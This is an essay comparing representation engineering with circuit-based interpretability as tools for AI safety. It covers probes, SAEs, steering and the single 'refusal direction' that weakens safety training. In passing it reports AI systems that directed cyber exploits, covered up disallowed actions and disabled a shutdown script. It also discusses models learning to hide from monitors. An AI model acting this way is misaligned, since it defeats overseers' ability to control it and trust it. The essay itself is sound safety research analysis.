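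Part of the reason was that the SAE lost relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Another possible reason is that "harmful intent" is not a single concept in the model, and the linear probe combines many weak clues that a small set of features cannot capture.

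The near-perfect score does not mean that detecting harmful intent is solved. The simple linear probe that DeepMind later tried on Gemini missed almost every attack hidden in a long prompt. The 2025 test exposed the weakness of the SAE probes, but it was too easy to show how good the linear probe was.

SAEs did help the team improve the test itself. A feature that seemed to respond to question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts suspiciously well, and the researchers realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the final scores slightly understate what the SAEs contributed.

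Smith and colleagues then gave basic SAE research a lower priority because of several negative results, including AxBench, and known flaws in SAEs. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### A wider test of probes

Detecting harmful intent might have been a bad task for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets ranging from grammar to whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two studies are not fully independent.

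The researchers looked for conditions where SAEs should have an advantage: very little training data, a rare category, mislabeled examples, and test data that differed from the training data. An SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two categories. The alternatives were five standard kinds of classifier trained on the activations.

In most of the tests, the researchers asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would help someone who tries them all, picks the one that does best on a validation set and then applies it to new data. An extra method can make the result worse, because it may do best on the validation set by luck.

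With plenty of balanced data, the imaginary user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce data or a rare category, the user chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but average performance still did not improve. When labels were wrong or the test data had changed, the validation set was unreliable, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on changed data.

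In one of the failures, a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. Anyone reading the label would have expected the feature to work in French too.

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why an earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. That study used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while their own probes used only the last token. When they copied the Anthropic approach, SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. When they also gave the baselines access to the whole prompt, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7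 per cent. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

The same happened with several apparent discoveries. The researchers used one SAE feature to find that AI-written texts in a dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human texts more often ended with a space. They reached the same conclusion with logistic regression by looking at the text that most activated it.

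SAEs did better on a grammar dataset. A feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the official labels, and a majority vote of three language models marked about a quarter of those labels as wrong. Logistic regression also flagged many of the faulty labels. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the regression was trained on the wrong labels. An SAE feature learned without labels could therefore be useful for checking badly labelled data.

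### Known concepts and unknown ones

All these comparisons test concepts that were named in advance. The best-performing methods can use labelled examples or a written description of the concept, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without information about which concepts will be tested. Similarly, classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than individual neurons did.

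An SAE would have trouble even in a fairer comparison if its dictionary missed most of the concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts.

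Marks, whose team had run the 2025 audit for a hidden objective, disputed how much could be concluded about SAEs from the probing results. In comments on the DeepMind post, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe to generalise, because a classifier that uses a few clear concepts is not necessarily more reliable than one that uses many. He added that a linear probe used only as a classifier should count as a non-interpretability baseline, since nobody needs to understand its direction. On that view, the probe's success does not count in favour of RepE either.

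Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that he would have accepted slightly worse results from SAEs. He took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. This is a fair criticism of SAEs as detectors, but it does not answer Marks's objection to using detection to test how well SAEs describe a model.

Marks thought a fairer comparison would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three datasets where SAE probes had performed poorly when the data changed. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight features by relevance and dropped the least relevant. AUROC rose by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than it had fallen when the data changed.

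None of these benchmarks tests circuit analysis, because no method in them has to trace a connection or explain how the model reached an answer. Marks's example of a suitable task comes closer to testing it. In earlier work on circuits made of SAE features, he and his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by switching off the features that people judged irrelevant, without using any examples labelled by gender. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had since proved effective too, so the task was easier than he had thought.

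The benchmarks also don't test whether a method can find a concept that nobody thought to look for. An SAE would score no higher on AxBench for drawing attention to something like OpenAI's "toxic persona". A test of discovery would need strong baselines. Marks noted that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good alternative to SAEs in the hidden-objective audit.

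## Which tradition should get the credit

Marks thought that a linear probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability at all. Others might credit the same probe to RepE because it reads a direction, or to circuit analysis because circuit researchers built it. Comparing the two records means first deciding which results belong to which tradition, and there are at least four ways to do that:

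1. Unit: a result belongs to RepE if the method works on patterns across a population of neurons, and to circuit analysis if it works on individual components and their connections.
2. Ancestry: a result belongs to the tradition that supplied its ideas.
3. People: a result belongs to the tradition in which the researchers had mainly worked.
4. Counterfactual: a tradition gets credit to the extent that the result would have come later, or never, without it.

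### Where steering and probing came from

Most of the ideas in RepE are older than the name, and Zou and colleagues did not claim they were new. They wrote in 2023 that they "identify and characterize" an emerging area, and they cited most of the work described here.

The idea that directions carry meaning became famous in 2013 through arithmetic on word vectors such as "king" and "queen". By 2016, researchers were doing similar arithmetic on image generators, where moving the activations along one direction made faces smile. Others were training probes on the middle layers of neural networks to find out what information those layers contained.

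Kim and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced concept activation vectors. Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. They collect pictures of stripes and other pictures, and train a linear probe to find the direction that separates the two sets. They then calculate how much a small move in that direction would change the "zebra" score. As in RepE, the user chooses the concept after the classifier has been trained and defines it by examples.

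Steering of language models also came first. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, trace it to a 2020 system that used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations as it wrote, and to a 2022 method that searched for steering vectors by gradient descent. Their own method, activation addition (ActAdd), needs no search because it uses the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", as the steering vector. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

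Two months earlier, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had steered models towards true answers. They trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best one distinguished true from false answers 83.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then shifted the outputs of only the heads whose probes were most accurate. On TruthfulQA, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

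The unit rule doesn't clearly place this method in either tradition, because the method selects individual components, as a circuit analyst would, and then moves their outputs along directions, as in RepE. Li, Patel and colleagues did not claim to understand mechanistically what the intervention did.

Turner and colleagues describe that work as independent of their own, and say that RepE "followed our work". Zou and colleagues added methods for reading and controlling many more concepts related to safety, a way to train the effect of steering into a model, and a name that helped turn scattered techniques into a research programme. But they wrote that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning", which is hard to reconcile with the existence of concept activation vectors.

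Later writers have applied the name RepE to work that predates it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, began its literature search from the paper by Zou and colleagues and the two steering papers that preceded it. That is reasonable for a survey, but it makes RepE look like the source of methods it inherited. Under the ancestry rule, much of the credit for steering and probing goes to researchers in computer vision and language processing who belonged to neither tradition.

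### What bottom-up research added

Circuit researchers also inherited the linear picture. Elhage and colleagues took the idea that features are directions partly from the 2013 work on word vectors. They added that networks are likely to represent features this way because most of a network's computation is linear and a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. They acknowledged that their demonstration of superposition also built on an older idea.

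The clearest bottom-up contribution to the linear representation hypothesis came from work on the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained to produce legal moves. Nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes did badly, which seemed to count against the hypothesis. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model does represent the board linearly, but in terms of whether each piece belongs to the player about to move. The earlier probes had been trained to classify pieces as black or white.

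The difference matters because the players alternate. If a direction has a value of +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black piece has a value of +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so its average is zero and the direction appears to contain no information about colour. Once the researchers probed for "mine" and "yours", linear probes worked, and simple vector arithmetic changed the model's moves. A RepE researcher who had started with the concept of colour could easily have concluded that there was no direction to find.

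Both 2023 steering papers also describe the model in terms of the residual stream, following Anthropic's 2021 framework. But steering did not require that framework, because the 2020 system predates it.

Influence has also run in the other direction. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that the success of steering vectors has helped researchers understand the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls that hypothesis a pillar of mechanistic interpretability, but says researchers still disagree on how to formulate it. Some mean only that each feature has its own direction, while others also require that features add and scale as vectors do. Bottom-up researchers mostly took probes from earlier work. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, many language processing researchers complained that the mechanistic community was "rediscovering" methods they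 had already refined.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that in 13 chat models with public weights, whether the model refuses a request depends largely on one direction in its activations. The finding exposed a weakness in safety training but did not itself provide a defence.

This is a RepE result by its unit of analysis, but the people behind it place it mostly in the bottom-up tradition. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor, two of the researchers did part of the work under him in the mentoring programme MATS, and the team explored the models with TransformerLens, a software library he co-wrote for studying transformers' internals. The project grew out of an attempt to understand refusal mechanistically in one Llama model. It also drew on steering research. Nina Panickssery, who first suggested looking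 for a refusal direction, had published work on steering, and the paper lists both mechanistic interpretability and activation steering as inspirations.

Neither tradition gets much exclusive credit under the counterfactual rule. Zou and colleagues had already used a harmfulness direction to increase refusals in 2023, so another group would probably have made the discovery before long.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) later used tools from both traditions. It compared 11 sets of prompts, covering cases such as dangerous requests and questions too vague to answer. The sets produced clearly different directions, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how it refused. Analysis with SAEs suggested that this was because the different kinds of refusal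 share a core of common features and add specialised ones for style and subject. Without that analysis, the steering experiments would have made refusal look simpler than it is.

### Eight results under four rules

The table applies the rules to eight results. "Bottom-up" in the people column means that at least some of the leading researchers had worked on circuits or SAEs. The last column is a judgement based on the available alternatives, since we can't test what would have happened otherwise.

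| Result | Unit | Ancestry | People | Without the tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Population | RepE and unlearning | RepE | A simple probe could have given most of the benefit |
| Refusal direction | Population | Steering, with bottom-up tools | Bottom-up | Others would probably have found it soon |
| Misuse probes for Gemini and Claude | Population | Probing, older than both traditions | Bottom-up | Probes would exist, but perhaps not in products so soon |
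| Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Population | Both | Bottom-up | Contrast vectors alone could have shown the main effect |
| Hidden-objective audit | Population, where teams used activations | SAEs and searches of the training data | Bottom-up | Searching the data might have been enough |
| Toxic persona feature | Population | SAEs | Bottom-up | A steering vector could have done the same, once someone suspected a persona |
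| Natural language autoencoders | Population | Language model training, with a goal like an SAE's | Bottom-up | Unclear |
| Claude's wrong answers under harmful framing | Components | Circuit analysis | Bottom-up | A repair might exist, but probably not the explanation |

RepE gets seven of the eight results if we assign credit by unit, but the bottom-up tradition gets seven if we assign it by people. Six results switch traditions depending on the rule, so a supporter of either side can claim a lopsided victory without getting any facts wrong.

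These totals also depend on which results are counted. Adding unlearning and the original honesty experiments would give RepE two more results under both rules. The unit rule also treats an SAE feature as a population-level object. Someone who thinks of SAEs as a way to find the parts of circuits would move the toxic persona feature, and perhaps both audits, to circuit analysis.

Several researchers have worked in both traditions. Hoagy Cunningham, who led Anthropic's work on misuse probes, was also first author on a 2023 paper about SAEs in language models. Joshua Engels worked on the probes for Gemini after helping to test SAEs on 113 datasets. Wes Gurnee contributed to the refusal paper, to attribution graphs and to the study of harmful framing. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both *Toy Models of Superposition* and the inference-time intervention paper.

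The counterfactual rule is the most relevant to Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint that money spent on bottom-up work could have done more good elsewhere, but it is also the hardest to apply. Two groups developed similar steering methods independently in 2023, which suggests that steering did not depend on any one group. Potts, however, credits causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements a simpler causal model, with improving methods for steering language models. He also says that the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue patterns it has seen earlier in a text, led to better designs for another kind of language model. That benefit came from circuit analysis, but it improved models' capabilities rather than their safety.

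### What counts as mechanistic

Some of the disagreement is about what "mechanistic" means. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word in interpretability research. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes, and the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural use refers to a particular community, and the broad cultural use to the whole field of interpretability. A probe that DeepMind's interpretability team trains to detect cyberattacks is mechanistic in every sense except the narrow technical one, because it only predicts.

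Surveys differ along the same lines. *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates RepE from mechanistic interpretability, as Bereska and Gavves do, but presents the two as complementary. Braun (2026) still separates them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strict definition also excludes concept-based methods, though they stress that this is not a judgement of the methods' usefulness.

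Other recent work groups the two traditions together. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) surveys "actionable" mechanistic interpretability. Its search terms included "neuron" and "circuit", yet several entries in its list of safety work combine probes on the residual stream with vector arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) covers RepE and steering in a section of its account of mechanistic interpretability. *RealControlBench* (2026) presents steering as a natural consequence of mechanistic findings, which gets the history partly backwards. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists steering vectors among mechanistic methods but says the term "has gone lax".

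The boundaries of RepE are just as uncertain. The 2025 taxonomy included only methods that identify the representation of a concept after training and use it to control behaviour. Read literally, those criteria exclude probes used only for monitoring. They also exclude circuit breakers and the random-direction version of unlearning, two of RepE's best-known safety results, because both retrain the model without first finding a concept.

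The definition of mechanistic interpretability has to be the same for successes and failures. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott use a broad definition when they count failures. If the field includes any method that tries to explain a model's behaviour or internals, then it includes probes and steering vectors, and RepE is one of its successes. But if it includes only circuit analysis, most of their five failures fall outside it. Defenders of bottom-up work make the opposite mistake when they claim every steering vector from an interpretability team as a success for the field.

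Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided that mistake when they announced their change of direction in 2025. They said their new approach was not really mechanistic interpretability. It includes any work that uses a model's internals or aims at understanding, whereas they had previously required both. They said the steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit used internals but was not interpretability, because its main purpose was control. They did not think the label mattered much, but they claimed that people who had done mechanistic interpretability had developed skills, tools and research taste that transfer well to other safety problems.

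Hendrycks thought the announcement confirmed that the original approach had failed. He said he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he was sceptical of that approach, and he partly blamed a culture of "genius worship" for keeping it dominant.

Both readings can be largely right, since DeepMind's team gave up on its central goal and its members went on to produce useful work. The point about skills is a good reason to hire people who have studied circuits, but a weaker reason to have trained them that way, because Turner's and Zou's groups learned to work with activations without first trying to reverse-engineer a model.

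### Results per unit of effort

A larger field should produce more results, so it seems fair to divide each tradition's output by the effort behind it. As an invented example, suppose RepE produced four results from 20 researcher-years and bottom-up work produced six from 60. Bottom-up work would have more results, but RepE would have twice as many per researcher-year (0.2 against 0.1).

The same rule has to assign both the results and the effort. Suppose that two of the six bottom-up results were probes, which took circuit researchers 10 of the 60 years. The unit rule assigns the probes to RepE, which then has six results. If the 10 years are also reassigned, RepE scores 6/30 = 0.2 and bottom-up work 4/50 = 0.08. If they are not, the scores are 6/20 = 0.3 and 4/60 = 0.07, and this error raises RepE's lead from 2.5 times to 4.5 times. It is the same mistake to credit the Gemini probes to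 RepE but count the salaries of DeepMind's interpretability team as spending on mechanistic interpretability.

There are too few real figures for the calculation anyway. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that companies and institutes have put "talent and millions of dollars" into interpretability over a decade and a half, but they give no breakdown, and the period includes work on saliency maps and feature visualisation. Nanda and his colleagues say they spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but not how many people did so. When critics asked them whether ambitious reverse-engineering was really overcrowded, they admitted they found it hard to tell. Their one useful figure is that the Anthropic team under Jack Lindsey, which did the steering for the Sonnet 4.5 audit, had five members.

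The original RepE paper has 21 authors and the refusal paper has seven, but these counts don't measure how long anyone worked. The refusal paper names two funders without giving amounts. A comparison would also have to divide up shared costs, such as software libraries and the training of the open models that both traditions study. Bottom-up work may have produced less per dollar or year of effort, but nobody has demonstrated this, and doing so would require figures for time and funding.

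## What a track record says about where to put research effort

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend moving effort from bottom-up to top-down work. The two track records support this only if an approach's past returns predict the return on the next unit of effort, a premise they don't state. This is a sensible default, since funders seldom have better evidence. But it fails if the next researcher will achieve much more or less than earlier ones did on average, or if the problems and tools have changed.

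### Average and marginal returns

Suppose that n researcher-years of work on an approach produce

R = k nᵖ

useful results, where k reflects how productive the approach is and p how quickly its returns diminish. If p is 1, each year produces as much as the one before. If p is below 1, each produces less. One more year then adds about

dR/dn = p × (R/n)

results, or p times the past average. If p is the same for both approaches, the one with the better average is also the better place for the next researcher. If p differs, the order can reverse. Take the invented averages used earlier, 0.2 results per researcher-year for RepE and 0.1 for bottom-up work. With p = 0.3 for RepE and 0.8 for bottom-up work, the next year would add 0.06 and 0.08 results respectively.

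Nobody has measured p for either approach. Either one may have found its easiest results early, RepE because its basic methods are simple, or bottom-up work because it began with the smallest models.

Some projects also produce nothing useful until they are nearly complete. A funder can't tell from a count of safety results whether such a project is well under way or impossible to finish, and needs evidence of progress towards completion instead.

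The Chinchilla study took months of manual work, but Claude agents have since run whole audits using neuron readings. This automation should help bottom-up work more than RepE, which needed less manual work to begin with.

### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave several reasons for abandoning complete reverse-engineering in December 2025. Progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, which involved large models, long written reasoning and many steps of action. SAEs still had large reconstruction errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Backup components made interventions hard to interpret, and models designed to be interpretable looked too expensive to build at the frontier. The team also thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within two to five years, and valued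 work that would be useful by then.

For these reasons, the team called reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argued that the next interpretability researcher would probably achieve more by working on safety-relevant tasks. The few available figures are consistent with pragmatic work being a minority of the field. Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Neel Nanda, said mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put pragmatic interpretability at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. But the recommendation depends on how researchers are currently distributed, so it will go out of date if enough of them follow it.

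Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's old focus as a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

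Interpretability research is urgent partly because a competing method, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey points out that investigating such incidents often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

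This changes how much we can learn about the future from past comparisons. When DeepMind investigated why Gemini disabled its shutdown script, reading the model's reasoning was enough, so methods that use activations had nothing to add. If written reasoning becomes less informative, those methods become more valuable in both traditions, even if they don't improve.

Both teams adopted a test of usefulness, which steering and probing often pass, but neither endorsed RepE itself. Google DeepMind's examples of simple methods to try first are prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's reasoning. Steering and probing are RepE methods, and the other two do not use activations. The team would also judge reverse-engineering by how much it helps on real tasks, so good results there could lead the team to return to it.

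Lindsey comes closer to Hendrycks's theory by including research on model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens works above the level of circuits because it reads whole activations. But unlike RepE, it doesn't require the user to name a concept first.

OpenAI has also recently shown interest in paying for bottom-up research. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability company, while staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons. Goodfire is also one of the four outside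 groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A company's interest is weak evidence that the research works, but it does show that not all potential funders have drawn Hendrycks's conclusion.

### The case for continuing bottom-up work

Amodei conceded in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a gap remained between theory and practical value. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He argued for continuing the work because developers can't rely on a model's behaviour to reveal deception when the model is trying to deceive them. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

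*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It still argues that interpretability is worth funding if the research makes earlier systems safer. An incomplete explanation or a fallible probe could meet that standard, which is lower than Amodei's.

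Amodei's own dates are a problem for his case. His forecast for an "MRI for AI" points to 2030 to 2035, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the tool could be three to nine years late. He hoped export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability, but even the full two years would not cover the shortest delay of three.

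Amodei concluded that interpretability needed to move faster, while DeepMind's team responded to short timelines by choosing quicker projects. DeepMind's response is stronger unless the slower programme would bring a very large benefit. If a programme needs eight years and there is a 30 per cent chance of having that long, its benefit must be more than three times that of a quick project, even if it is certain to succeed given the time.

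*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, argues that the payoff could be that large. If developers don't know why a safety method works, it may stop working on a future model without warning. Understanding why it works would help them predict when it will fail. The post compares having this understanding to using a proper debugger instead of adding print statements to a program and guessing from the output.

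The post also offers evidence of measurable progress in circuit analysis, though there is still a very long way to go. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team trained new, sparse models from scratch to do this, so nobody yet knows whether the gain will carry over to existing models. The post also reports that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. The team's next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

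One commenter doubted that anyone could ever finish this research, since answering a question about a model with complete confidence would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could invalidate the answer. The commenter still wanted the research in the overall portfolio, because it might produce new tools and was more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a broader objection in the comments on Google DeepMind's announcement. He argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and who might have been discouraged by a requirement to produce useful results within ten years. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from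 incremental work. Another commenter noted that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

DeepMind's team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but its members disagreed about how much priority to give it. They expected the field to do too much of it because many researchers enjoy it most. Ngo's examples also leave out the curious people whose work produced nothing useful. His objection is a good reason not to reject research merely because it lacks a plan for impact, but it doesn't help a funder choose between circuits, representations and any other subject that somebody finds fascinating.

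Cammarata gives a more specific reason to discount the record, which is that bottom-up researchers may have spent years on the wrong problem. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign of superposition and thought later neurons recovered the car from the mixture. In an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, Cammarata argues that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

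Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model, roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seem to mix several ideas are extending a single one. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

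If this is right, SAEs were largely a solution to a problem that large models don't have, and their disappointing record is little evidence of whether studying neurons directly will work. Shone and Dunlap's audits give some separate support to studying neurons directly. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, bases the Qwen figures on preliminary audits, and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job. Small networks do use superposition under the right conditions, and how much large ones rely on it is still an open question. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not explain how billions of connections combine the neurons.

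The essay also gives funders a reason for caution. By Cammarata's account, much of the field built its research on a theory whose best-known examples it had misread. Similar promises have been made before. Olah (2023) described in *Interpretability Dreams* what might become possible once researchers overcame superposition. Two years later, Amodei thought the field was close to "cracking interpretability in a big way". Cammarata now thinks superposition was never the main obstacle. A funder could reasonably ask for a result within a year or two, such as neurons beating both SAEs and steering vectors in blind audits by independent teams, before paying for a much longer programme.

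### Known and unknown dangers

Past results are most informative when the new problem resembles the old one. Developers who want to detect requests for help with cyberattacks know what they are looking for and can collect labelled examples. Probes already detect these requests well using very little compute, so a developer who needs to detect another kind of misuse should probably start with a probe. A circuit might explain the probe's mistakes, but there is little reason to expect it to detect misuse better.

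Some dangers have no labelled examples, and may not even have been identified, so RepE has nothing to start from. Google DeepMind concluded from its own work that SAEs are powerful for discovering unexpected things, but that researchers who know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it. OpenAI's discovery of a toxic persona with an SAE fits this pattern. A track record that credits only the final detector will therefore undervalue the method used to find the danger.

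This favours bottom-up tools over RepE, but it doesn't necessarily favour circuit analysis. Features, neurons, descriptions of activations and searches of training data have all helped reveal unexpected problems without anyone tracing a circuit.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, has a more ambitious plan for addressing unknown dangers. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a developer who tests it on 100,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate such risks without observing a failure. Researchers would detect structure in the model as training adds it, use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour, and calculate how often catastrophic failures are likely on a given range of inputs. They would then train the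 model to lower the estimated failure rate. ARC still has to develop the estimators, so its plan has no safety record to judge. If research effort were allocated by past results, the plan would receive none, although it addresses a case in which neither a probe nor a behavioural test has any examples to work with.

A known danger can also become harder to recognise if developers train a model against a detector, because this rewards the model for hiding whatever the detector picks up. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become, and that deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead. No one has yet shown that circuit-based explanations would be harder to evade, but research on that question could matter even where probes currently work well.
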